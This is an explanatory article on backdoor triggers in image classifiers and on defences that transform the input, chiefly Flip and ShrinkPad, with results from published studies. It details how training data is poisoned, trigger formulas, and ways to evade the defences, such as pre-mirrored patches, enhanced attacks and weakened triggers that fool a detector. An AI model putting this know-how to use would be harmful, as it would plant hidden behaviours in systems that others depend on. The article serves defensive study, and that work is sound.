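# Geometric and compression transformations against image backdoor triggers

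## What are image backdoors, and what is done to the image before classification?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label, such as "deer" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in the network during training. The network classifies ordinary pictures about as well as one without a backdoor. But when a picture carries the trigger, a pattern or change that the attacker chose in advance, the network returns the attacker's label, whatever the picture shows.

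An easy countermeasure for people who run a classifier they did not train is to change every incoming image slightly before classification, for example by mirroring, shrinking or blurring it, or saving it as a JPEG. This is meant to stop the trigger from working while keeping the subject of the image recognizable. It looked very effective against simple triggers in experiments from 2020 to 2023, but tests from 2025 and 2026 are often less favourable.

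### Planting the backdoor

Most later work starts from the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its scenario, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends the training images and the network's design to an outside firm, which returns trained weights. The user tests the network on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A malicious trainer therefore has to deliver a network that passes this test and still responds to the trigger.

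An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) does this with small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker pastes a black-and-white square of 3×3 pixels into the corner of some training images, changes their labels to "deer", and mixes them with the untouched images. Training then runs as usual. The training data now contains frogs labelled "frog" and frogs with the square labelled "deer". Only the square distinguishes the two groups, so the network learns to associate it with "deer".

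Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training set, but an attacker can succeed with far less. In the face-recognition experiments in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), about 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000 were enough for the attack to work more than 90% of the time.

Checking accuracy on clean images does not reveal the backdoor. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points when the attack made the network label one chosen digit as another, while over 99.9% of the triggered digits got the attacker's label. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their backdoored network labelled the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

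### The triggers that recur

Li and colleagues write the pasting step as a formula:

$$x' = (1 - a)\,x + a\,t$$

Here *x* is the original image, *t* is the trigger image and *x'* is the resulting triggered image. Each is a grid of pixel values from 0 to 255, with separate red, green and blue layers. The grid *a* is the same size and holds opacities between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The trigger pixel replaces the original where *a* is 1 and has no effect where *a* is 0. For the corner patch on a 32×32 image, *a* is 1 at nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015. Values in between give a see-through trigger. With *a* = 0.2, an image pixel of 100 under a white trigger pixel of 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

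The patch from *BadNets* is the standard patch trigger, confined to a small area. The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues is a whole-image trigger, with a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise as *t*, applied across the whole picture at one low opacity. Li and colleagues also report on a "Blended Attack" in their 2020 results, but theirs is the same 3×3 corner square at an opacity of 0.2, so their figures apply to a faint patch and are weak evidence about overlays.

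Wrong labels can expose an attack, because a person who looks through the training data may notice a frog labelled "deer". The attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) avoids wrong labels by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. It distorts these images slightly to make them hard for the network to recognise, so the network relies on the trigger instead. A more robust version of the trigger repeats the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a left-to-right flip leaves it unchanged.

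Two other triggers do not fit the formula because they add no separate picture to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image with a small, smooth warp, the same one every time. It also trains the network on randomly warped images with correct labels, so that the network learns to respond only to the chosen warp. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the colour depth, by default from the usual 8 bits per channel to 5, which leaves 32 shades per channel instead of 256. It then applies dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels so that no visible bands appear.

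*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes the SIG attack, which adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class without changing their labels. On traffic sign images 32 pixels wide, the pattern raises and lowers the brightness by up to 20 units, repeating six times from left to right.

That count of six is a spatial frequency, which measures how quickly the pixel values change across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while edges, fur and camera noise have high ones. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from very slow to very fast, and gives the strength of each. A 32×32 image yields 1,024 such strengths per colour layer, and in natural photographs the slow patterns carry most of the total. A low-pass filter, such as a blur, keeps the slow patterns and weakens the fast ones.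 A small patch with sharp edges spreads over many frequencies at once, but an attacker can also change chosen frequencies directly. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes FTrojan, an attack that strengthens one middle and one high frequency in the colour layers, to which human eyes are less sensitive than to brightness, and then converts the result back into an ordinary image. A trigger in the high frequencies is hard to see but can be erased by a low-pass filter, while one in the low frequencies resists the filter but becomes visible if it is too strong.

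Most of these triggers are static, meaning that they have the same appearance and position in training and at test time. The warp and the colour reduction are less clear cases because each follows a fixed rule, but which pixels change, and by how much, depends on the image.

### Classifying a changed image

Li and colleagues define the defence as predicting on *T(x)* instead of the image *x*, where *T* is a transformation such as a flip, a blur, JPEG compression or ShrinkPad. ShrinkPad shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position inside a black frame of the original size. The defence does not change the network.

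This defence requires no clean images, access to the weights or retraining, and the defender need not know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical user as someone who buys or downloads a finished model from a third party and lacks the resources to alter it. The defence also works when the model sits behind a web service that accepts images and returns labels, where many stronger defences are impossible.

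The transformation can be applied without clean images, but a defender who has none cannot measure how much it reduces accuracy, or choose sensibly between a mild version and a severe one. Partly for this reason, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, treats a small trusted set of clean images as a standard assumption across the field.

The backdoor also remains in the weights. *T* can only keep the trigger from reaching the network in the form the network learned. The attack still works if a triggered image bypasses *T* or if the trigger survives it. An attacker can prepare for *T* with an enhanced attack, which trains the network on triggered images that have already been randomly transformed.

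The defender does not know which images carry a trigger, so *T* has to change all of them, including those from ordinary users. Chen, Shao and colleagues see this lack of knowledge as the root of the defence's main difficulty, which is that a stronger transformation disables more triggers but also damages the features the network needs to classify images correctly.

### Measuring whether it worked

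The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from outside the attacker's target class that the model assigns to that class. Turner and colleagues and Li and colleagues both exclude images of the target class in their definitions. Otherwise, correct classifications would count as successful attacks. If the target is "deer" and one test image in ten shows a deer, even a harmless model would have an ASR of around 10%.

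Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly, with the defence running if there is one. Papers also call it benign accuracy or standard test accuracy.

Poisoned accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their true label. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) argue that a deployed system needs high poisoned accuracy more than it needs to block the attack. Their example is a car that encounters a traffic sign with a malicious sticker. The car cannot just discard the image, because it has to know what the sign says. With no defence in place, poisoned accuracy is close to zero. On one network trained on small photographs, they measured 5.27% for the *BadNets* patch, 3.90% for WaNet, 0.39% for BppAttack, 0.18% for Blended and 0.00% for FTrojan, although clean accuracy was above 90% in every case.

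A low ASR does not imply a high poisoned accuracy. For example, suppose that 100 test images, none showing a deer, all carry a trigger whose target is "deer".

| Treatment (invented figures) | Labelled "deer" | True label | Some other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Mild transformation | 3 | 88 | 9 |
| Severe transformation | 3 | 41 | 56 |

Both transformations reduce the ASR from 97% to 3%, but the mild one recovers the true label for 88 images and the severe one for only 41. After the severe transformation, another 56 images are classified as neither the attacker's target nor the true label, because the transformation damages the picture along with the trigger. ASR doesn't count these errors, so a classifier that gave every image the same non-target label would have a perfect ASR of 0%.

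The final 3% need not be the backdoor's doing, either. A perfectly honest network mistakes the occasional horse for a deer.

Incomplete reporting makes this harder to judge. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defences published at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported an attack success rate (ASR), but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Li and colleagues' main comparison of defences includes ASR and clean accuracy but not poisoned accuracy, so it doesn't show how many triggered images were assigned their true label.

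### The test images

Six collections of images turn up repeatedly in the experiments.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32, colour |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | Resized to 32×32, colour |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing, 10 classes | 28×28, greyscale |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Everyday objects and animals, 200 classes | 64×64, colour |
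| PubFig | Faces of public figures, 200 people | Resized to 224×224, colour |
| ImageNet | Objects and animals, 1,000 classes | Resized to 224×224, colour |

Researchers often use only part of the larger datasets. Wang, Yao and colleagues, for instance, used 16 classes from ImageNet and 60 people from PubFig. A result reported "on ImageNet" may therefore be for a much easier task than telling 1,000 classes apart.

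Papers tend to state the strength of these defensive transformations in pixels, so the same setting affects small images more than large ones. Shrinking by four pixels removes an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 2% of the width of a 224-pixel one. A blur that obscures the object in a 32-pixel image may hardly show on a large photograph. A setting that works on one dataset may therefore not work on another, and most of the evidence comes from small images. Abad and colleagues report that over 73% of the defences in their survey were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of 28×28 handwritten digits, while the full ImageNet appeared in only about 20% of the papers.

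## Why can moving a trigger by two or three pixels disable it?

When every poisoned training image carries the same square in the same corner, training never rewards the network for responding to that square anywhere else. Li and colleagues measured how narrow the learned response can be by varying either the trigger's location or its appearance at test time while holding the other fixed. They defined location as the position of the bottom-right pixel of the smallest box that encloses the trigger, and appearance as the colour values inside that box and their arrangement.

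### Moving the patch and changing its brightness

Li and colleagues planted a *BadNets* backdoor in the image networks VGG-19 and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels, with values of 0 and 128, in the right-hand corner. The ASR was 100% with the square in its usual place. They then tested the square at other positions in the test images. Moving it by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, brought the ASR below 50%.

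Two or three pixels is a long way relative to a small patch. After a sideways move of two pixels, a 3×3 square covers only three of its nine original positions, and after three pixels it covers none. If the network relies on the values at those nine positions, moving the patch is almost the same as deleting it. An ASR somewhere below 50% is still far from safe, though. Flipping and ShrinkPad-4, which change the pattern as well as its position, reduced the ASR to between 0.8% and 1.6% for a similar patch.

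Convolutional networks such as VGG-19 and ResNet-34 can be sensitive to a trigger's position even though they slide the same small filters over the whole image. A filter that responds to the square in one corner should respond to it anywhere, but later layers combine these responses and can learn to weight them differently depending on where in the image they arose. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023), Abad and colleagues also infer that networks sometimes use a trigger's absolute position.

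Small shifts and rotations can also make a network misclassify ordinary objects. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) tests networks against an adversary that searches for a shift or rotation that causes such an error. Adding random shifts and rotations to the training images raised accuracy under this search by 60% to 70% on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but by less than 3% on ImageNet. Tolerance to shifts therefore depends partly on the training images. In Li and colleagues' experiment, random cropping moved the animals and vehicles by up to four pixels during training, but the patch was added after the cropping, so it never moved. This probably explains much of why a small shift weakens the trigger but leaves the object recognisable.

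In the appearance test, Li and colleagues kept the patch in place and changed only its grey pixels, from 128 to other values between 0 and 255. Darkening them reduced the ASR sharply, but brightening them had no effect, although 255 is about as far from 128 as 0 is. So the network does not need an exact match. It plausibly responds to the contrast between the light and dark pixels, with any contrast at least as strong as the one in training being enough. At 0, the grey pixels are as black as their neighbours and the pattern disappears. Li and colleagues are more cautious, since appearance can change in many ways and they tried only one.

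Other experiments fit the contrast explanation. Turner and colleagues trained networks on a faint version of their trigger, which raised or lowered pixel values by only 16, and then tested them with the fully visible version. Wherever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the visible one reached essentially 100%. *A4O* (2025) reports that the ASR falls as the trigger gets weaker than it was in training, for several kinds of trigger including the WaNet warp and the Blended overlay.

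ASR can fall only slightly when the trigger is weaker at test time than in training. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR of 91.62% for a trigger trained at full intensity and tested at 0.7 of that, against 99.65% when the intensities matched. The weaker trigger also largely defeated the Scale-Up detector. The detector's score for telling triggered images from clean ones fell from 0.96 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. An attacker might accept a small loss of ASR to evade detection.

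### Noise and colour changes

A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't darken the patch alone, but can change the appearance of the whole image. Li and colleagues tried this on ResNet-34 by adding to every pixel a random value drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation sets the typical size of the change, on the scale from 0 to 255. The "faint patch" below is the 3×3 square at an opacity of 0.2.

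| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy, *BadNets* patch | ASR, *BadNets* patch | Clean accuracy, faint patch | ASR, faint patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.1% | 100% | 93.1% | 100% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 100% | 90.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 100% | 81.4% | 100% |
| 15 | 58.1% | 99.9% or more | 64.5% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 36.4% | 100% | 46.0% | 99.5% |

At the strongest noise setting, the network misclassified nearly two thirds of the clean images, but the patch still worked every time. Against the label-consistent attack, the noise slightly raised the ASR, from 98.7% to 99.6%. Perhaps the trigger had more influence on the prediction because the noise had damaged the object.

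The trigger's high contrast helps explain its robustness to noise. The black and white pixels in the *BadNets* patch differ by 255, so noise with a standard deviation of 20 hardly disturbs the pattern. At an opacity of 0.2, the difference falls to 51, which is still about two and a half times the standard deviation of the noise. Much of the detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog probably has less contrast than that.

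*Mask and Restore* (2023) describes the same problem with noise-based defences: weak noise leaves the backdoor working, and strong noise may destroy the image's content. Yet Ahlers and colleagues, citing earlier work, base one part of their 2026 repair method on the assumption that corruptions such as noise, blur and JPEG compression damage trigger features more than object features. Li and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite for noise and these small patches.

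Colour changes had little effect on how well the networks recognised either the trigger or the object. Li and colleagues randomly altered hue, contrast, brightness or saturation, with maximum strengths from 0.1 to 0.4. The *BadNets* patch kept an ASR of 100% in every test. The lowest ASR for any attack was 92.6%, for the label-consistent trigger under the strongest brightness changes. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within one or two percentage points of normal, except under hue changes. The strongest hue changes lowered it from 94.1% to 88.5% in the *BadNets* network.

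This is consistent with the darkening experiment. At a strength of 0.4, the software multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, so many images get brighter. Even in the darkest case, a white trigger pixel drops only from 255 to 153, and the picture around it gets darker too.

Li and colleagues recommend spatial transformations over noise and colour changes, and their results support this for a static patch. The stronger claim that position matters more than appearance is harder to establish, because the tests changed the patch by different amounts. A three-pixel shift replaces all nine values at the trained position with ordinary picture content, while noise at a standard deviation of 20 typically changes each value by less than a tenth of the available range. Darkening the patch far enough also weakened the attack, even though the patch stayed in place. Moving the trigger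 has the advantage of reducing accuracy on clean images only slightly, because the network already tolerates small shifts of the object.

### What happens inside the network

If a shifted trigger no longer activates the backdoor, the network should process the image much like a clean one. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in two ways.

Saliency maps show how strongly the score for a label would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. On ordinary triggered images, the sensitive pixels lay mainly in the trigger, and the outline of the object hardly showed. After ShrinkPad-4, the sensitive pixels lay mainly on the object. In a network trained with transformed triggers as part of an enhanced attack, they stayed on the trigger even after the transformation.

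The maps are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues computed each one for the label the network had predicted. Once a transformed picture of a frog gets the label "frog" again, its map shows which pixels matter for "frog", and those are likely to be on the frog anyway. The maps illustrate the change in classification, but they can't independently explain it.

The other method traces "critical data routing paths", the parts of the network that matter most for a particular image. A layer's output consists of many channels, each produced by a different filter. The method attaches an adjustable gate to every channel and then finds gate settings that solve

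$$\min_{\Lambda}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_{i} |\lambda_i|_1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Here *f(x)* is the network's normal output for image *x*, and *f(x;Λ)* is its output with the gates in place. The function *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are, and *λᵢ* holds the gate values for layer *i*. The second term penalises open gates, and *γ* sets the size of the penalty. Minimising the expression closes the channels that the network does not need for this image, and the pattern of open gates across the layers is the path.

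Li and colleagues obtained gate values for 100 clean test images from outside the target class, for the same images with the trigger, and for the triggered images after transformation. They then correlated the gate values layer by layer. With the standard attack, the transformed triggered images had paths similar to those of the clean images, while the untransformed triggered images had different ones. With the enhanced attack, the triggered images had similar paths with and without transformation, and these paths differed from those of the clean images.

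This goes further than the saliency maps because it compares intermediate layers and uses 100 images. But it is partly circular in the same way. The method chooses gates to reproduce the network's output, so images with the same output may well have similar gates for that reason alone.

Studies by other groups support the first half of the account, that a working trigger takes over the prediction. Abad and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a related method that highlights influential regions of an image, to draw maps for both the true label and the attacker's label. The highlighted region moved towards the trigger in three of their four types of network. The exception was AlexNet, in which the backdoor worked poorly anyway. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, found a similar movement in chest X-rays.

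A trigger can still have an effect inside the network when the ASR is low. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes a training procedure that deliberately lowers the ASR. Ordinary backdoored models show strong activation around the trigger, while in the altered models this activation is weaker and more diffuse but still visible. The procedure changes the network, whereas Li and colleagues changed the image, so the result is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to treat "similar to a clean image" as "identical".

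### When cropping comes after stamping

Li and colleagues' training setup made the trigger likely to depend on its exact position. They poisoned a quarter of the training images, with the patch in exactly the same place in each. They added the patch after random cropping, which pads each side of the image by four pixels and cuts out a random 32×32 window, so the cropping did not vary the patch's position.

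The reverse order would have produced very different training data. If the patch is flush with the corner, 25 of the 81 possible windows keep it whole, each at a different position up to four pixels from the corner in either direction. Another 24 cut off part of it, and 32 remove it completely. The network would have trained on the same kind of shifts that disabled the trigger in the location experiment, though with fewer intact examples.

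Whether the trigger can realistically be stamped after cropping depends on the attacker. An outside firm that runs the whole training, as in the original *BadNets* scenario, can crop first and stamp later. Someone who only adds poisoned images to a public dataset cannot, because the victim's software crops the images after loading them. The location result therefore applies most directly to a malicious trainer, who could also avoid the weakness by choosing an enhanced attack.

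Turner and colleagues added the trigger to CIFAR-10 images before applying random flips and two-pixel crops, as happens when an attacker poisons a dataset. Without the flips and crops, a patch in one corner and a version repeated in all four corners performed about equally well. With them, the one-corner patch became "essentially ineffective", while the four-corner version improved. They suggest that the varied images made the task harder, so the network relied more on the trigger.

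The one-corner trigger failed at a different stage, during training. The network never learned it well, so it didn't work at test time even in its original position. The attack was also label-consistent and was tested on only one target class ("frog"). Label-consistent attacks are harder to plant because the network can often learn the correct label from the object alone. In the same study, a standard attack with wrong labels succeeded with only about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, so the one-corner result may not carry over to standard attacks.

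*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), which also studies attacks that keep the correct labels, reports a similar "destructive effect" on fixed triggers from random rotations, resized crops and flips during training. Even changes that leave the patch where it is can interfere with learning. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another and mixes their labels accordingly, reduced the success of a 4×4 patch on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 36%. Mixup, which blends two whole images, did not stop the attack.

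But a network can learn a trigger in many positions if enough poisoned images show it in different places. Nwadike and colleagues put a small black square on 40% of their training X-rays, either always in the centre or at random positions. They counted an attack as successful when the network gave the attacker's chosen disease a probability of at least 0.9. During training, the success rate ranged from 67.4% to 99.8% with the fixed square and from 90.2% to 99.1% with the random one. Random placement did little to weaken the attack, at least at this very high poisoning rate.

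Placing the trigger at random positions can even help the attack at much lower poisoning rates. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) studies networks that learn which examples belong together, without a fixed list of labels. With fewer than about 300 poisoned examples in a dataset of three million, keeping the patch in one place worked better. Above that number, random placement was much more effective, and the attack then worked equally well when the patch was at random positions in the test images.

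Patch size and poisoning rate also affect whether position matters, although the best evidence on them does not involve moving a trigger after training. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. For the *BadNets* attack, they used square patches 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image. On CIFAR-10, patches below 8% worked about equally well in any corner and worse in the middle. At 8%, position made no noticeable difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack generally needed a patch in the middle. Size mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one ResNet comparison at 1% poisoning, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image width raised the ASR from 40% to over 90%.

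Abad and colleagues take the differences between positions as a sign that networks use absolute location. The differences could also arise because a patch in the middle covers the object and competes with more detail than one in a plain corner. Even a patch that is easy to learn in every position could fail when moved from one to another.

Using a low poisoning rate does not generally seem to remove an attack's sensitivity to mismatched triggers. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a range of earlier attacks at poisoning rates far below the 25% used by Li and colleagues, then tested them with altered triggers that had not appeared in training. Most worked well with the exact training trigger but lost much more of their success with the altered ones than the paper's new attack did.

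None of these studies repeats the location map for the most relevant case, a patch on wrongly labelled images that random cropping had already shifted during training. The random-placement results suggest that such a patch would often still work after being moved two or three pixels, as long as cropping left it intact in enough of the poisoned images.

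## How do flipping and shrinking with padding work?

Moving the whole image also moves any trigger in it. Li and colleagues tested Flip, which mirrors the image from left to right, and ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and adds padding. Both give the network an image of the usual size.

### Flip

Flip reverses the order of the pixels in every row. In an image 32 pixels wide, with columns numbered from 0 to 31, the pixel in column *c* goes to column 31 − *c*. The colour values do not change.

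A 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner, centred on row 30 and column 30, covers columns 29 to 31. The flip moves its centre to column 1, so it covers columns 0 to 2. The flip also mirrors the pattern inside the patch and fills its old position with whatever was in the bottom left corner, usually background. The patch has moved 29 pixels, whereas a move of two or three was enough to bring the ASR below 50% in the location experiment.

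A mirrored frog still looks like a frog, so the network can usually classify the flipped picture. But flipping can change an image's class, as when a "keep left" sign becomes a "keep right" sign.

Flip involves no randomness, so an attacker who expects it can easily get around it without changing the training. The attacker can stamp a mirrored patch in the bottom left corner of the test image, and the defence will move it to the bottom right in exactly the form the network learned. The defender could flip a random half of the images, but then about half of the ordinary triggers would get through.

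### ShrinkPad

ShrinkPad first reduces the height and width by a few pixels. ShrinkPad-4 turns a 32×32 image into a 28×28 one. The new pixels do not line up with the old ones, so the software has to calculate their values. Li and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which finds the point in the old image that corresponds to a new pixel and takes a weighted average of the four old pixels around it, with nearer pixels counting for more. Under a common convention, new column *u* corresponds to this position in the old image:

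$$s = \left(u + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{32}{28} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For column 26 of the small image, *s* is about 29.79. The new pixel therefore takes about 79% of its value from old column 30 and 21% from old column 29. The same mixing happens between rows.

This changes how the patch looks. Suppose that one row of it is white, black, white, with values of 255, 0 and 255, and that the picture next to it has a value of 100. Mixing along the row alone gives about 200, 55 and 237. The first value is part patch and part picture, because the patch is now only 3 × 28/32 ≈ 2.6 pixels wide. The contrast between the first two pixels has dropped from 255 to 145. (Some image software averages over a wider area when it shrinks a picture, so the exact values vary.)

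ShrinkPad then puts the small image into a black 32×32 frame. ShrinkPad-4 leaves four spare rows and four spare columns. It puts a random number of the rows above the image and the rest below, and splits the columns between left and right in the same way.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, had already proposed a similar procedure against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network misclassify them, even if it has no backdoor. Their version starts with a 299-pixel image, resizes it to a random width and height of 299 to 330 pixels, and pads it with black to 331. For an image of width *W′* and height *H′* in a frame of width *W″* and height *H″*, they count the possible placements as

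$$(W'' - W' + 1)(H'' - H' + 1)$$

This gives 5 × 5 = 25 placements for ShrinkPad-4 and 3 × 3 = 9 for ShrinkPad-2. Xie and colleagues also vary the size, which gives 12,528 combinations, and they thought it computationally impossible for an attacker to prepare for all of them at once. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed the defence by optimising the adversarial changes over the whole range of random transformations. Enhanced attacks on ShrinkPad use a similar idea, but the attacker applies the random transformations during training.

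### Where the patch ends up

If ShrinkPad removes *k* pixels from a 32-pixel image, a point at position *p* on either axis moves to

$$p' = \left(p + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{k}{32}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} + d, \qquad d \in \{0, 1, \dots, k\}$$

where *d* is the random offset. For the corner patch, *p* is 30 on both axes. ShrinkPad-4 maps the centre to about 26.2 and then adds between 0 and 4, so it ends up at 26.2, 27.2, 28.2, 29.2 or 30.2. Only the last two positions are within one pixel of the old one. The same goes for the other axis, so the patch is within one pixel of its old position on both axes in 2 × 2 = 4 of the 25 placements.

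With ShrinkPad-2, the patch is about 2.8 pixels wide and its centre lands at 28.1, 29.1 or 30.1 along each axis. Two of these positions are again close enough, but there are fewer placements in all, so the share is 4 of 9. The table compares this calculation with the ASR that Li and colleagues measured for the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10.

| Pixels removed | Placements within one pixel on both axes | ASR, ResNet-34 | ASR, VGG-19 |
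|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 58.1% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 14.9% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The ASR falls with the share of close placements, but it is lower than that share in every row. So a trigger that lands within a pixel of its old position often fails to activate the backdoor.

The best placement for the attacker has the largest offset on both axes, which returns the patch to within a fifth of a pixel of its original position. If all placements are equally likely, ShrinkPad-4 produces this one 4% of the time. The measured ASR is only about 1.5%, so the trigger must fail more than half the time even in this placement. Interpolation smears the pattern and lowers its contrast, which probably explains these failures.

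With ShrinkPad-2, the best placement comes up 11% of the time. The measured ASRs of 14.9% and 22.7% are higher, so the trigger must also work in some placements where it is about a pixel off. ShrinkPad-2 also distorts the pattern less, turning the same row of white, black, white into roughly 229, 26 and 247. A larger shrink therefore seems to help the defender in two ways, by scattering the patch more widely and by blurring it more. Li and colleagues did not test these effects separately. Shrinking the image but always placing it in the same corner of the frame would show the effect of blurring alone.

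The formula also shows that how far a patch moves depends on where it starts. ShrinkPad-4 can move the corner patch by up to 3.8 pixels on each axis, but a point in the exact centre of the image by at most two pixels. BackdoorBox, a software toolbox from Li's group, accordingly describes ShrinkPad as a defence against triggers in corners. A patch in the middle would probably survive ShrinkPad more often.

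### The original tests

In 2020, Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 with "deer" as the target label: the *BadNets* patch, a faint version of it, and the label-consistent attack. This third attack used a symmetrical trigger at an opacity of 0.25 and poisoned a quarter of the deer images, or 2.5% of the training set. The table gives the ASR for ResNet-34, with clean accuracy in brackets, and includes three established defences for comparison.

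| Defence | *BadNets* patch | Faint patch | Label-consistent | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (94.1%) | 100% (93.1%) | 98.7% (93.1%) | – |
| Flip | 0.8% (93.6%) | 0.8% (92.8%) | 98.8% (92.3%) | 0 |
| ShrinkPad-2 | 14.9% (92.1%) | 18.2% (90.9%) | 24.2% (90.5%) | 0 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 1.5% (91.4%) | 1.8% (90.6%) | 4.8% (89.9%) | 0 |
| Fine-pruning | 0% (92.1%) | 0.3% (91.9%) | 18.9% (92.0%) | about 600 s |
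| Neural Cleanse | 0.7% (91.4%) | 0.5% (91.4%) | 1.4% (91.2%) | about 80,000 s |
| Autoencoder | 2.7% (87.5%) | 1.9% (87.2%) | 2.1% (88.4%) | about 2,000 s |

Results on VGG-19 were similar. Flip reduced the ASR to 1.1% for the *BadNets* patch and 0.9% for the faint one, but left it at 95.7% for the label-consistent attack. ShrinkPad-4 reduced the three ASRs to 1.6%, 1.8% and 3.7%, respectively. ShrinkPad-2 was much less reliable on this network, with ASRs of 22.7%, 40.8% and 67.1%.

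Ordinary mistakes probably account for most of the ASR that remains after Flip in the two cases where it worked. With Flip, the ResNet-34 network with the *BadNets* backdoor misclassified 6.4% of clean images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.7% of the images of other classes would be labeled "deer" without any trigger, close to the measured ASR of 0.8%. The same estimate for ShrinkPad-4 is about 1%, against a measured 1.5%, which leaves very little to attribute to the trigger. For the label-consistent attack, it is 1.1% against 4.8%, so the trigger apparently still worked on a few percent of images.

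Flip reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in all six combinations of network and attack. ShrinkPad-4 reduced it by 2.5 to 3.2 points on ResNet-34 and by 3.2 to 4.3 points on VGG-19. Li and colleagues expected small losses because training had already exposed the network to similar changes in ordinary images.

Clean accuracy did not fall steadily as the amount of shrinking increased. In the *BadNets* test on ResNet-34, it was 90.9% with ShrinkPad-1 and 91.4% with ShrinkPad-4. Even a one-pixel shrink makes the software recalculate nearly the whole image, and this resampling may lower accuracy more than the reduction in size does. ShrinkPad-1 is a poor choice, since it lowered accuracy about as much as ShrinkPad-4 and left the ASR at 58.1%.

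Later tests of ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 with *BadNets* triggers found far larger losses. Clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 58.0% in *SemPurify* (2026) and from 91.3% to 70.4% in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026).

### Why Flip failed against the symmetrical trigger

The label-consistent trigger has a mirrored copy of its pattern in every corner, so a flip only makes the copies change places.

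The pasting formula makes this precise. Write *F* for the flip. The trigger *t* and the opacity grid *a* are both symmetrical, so *F(t)* = *t* and *F(a)* = *a*. Flipping a triggered image then gives

$$F\big((1 - a)\,x + a\,t\big) = (1 - a)\,F(x) + a\,t$$

The right-hand side is the image the attacker would get by mirroring the clean picture first and then adding the trigger as usual. The network therefore receives a mirrored frog with a perfect trigger on it. As expected, the ASR barely changed, at 98.8% with Flip and 98.7% without.

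Turner and colleagues designed the trigger to survive the random flips that many people apply to their training images, not to beat this defence. But a trigger that survives those flips also survives a flip at test time. Flipping the image upside down would not help either, because the trigger is also symmetric from top to bottom.

ShrinkPad works better here because it changes the distances between the four patches. The centres of the left and right patches are 29 pixels apart, and ShrinkPad-4 reduces this to about 25.4, so no placement can line up both sides with their old positions. Any one of the four patches can still return to its own corner, which happens in 4 of the 25 placements, compared with 1 of 25 for a single patch.

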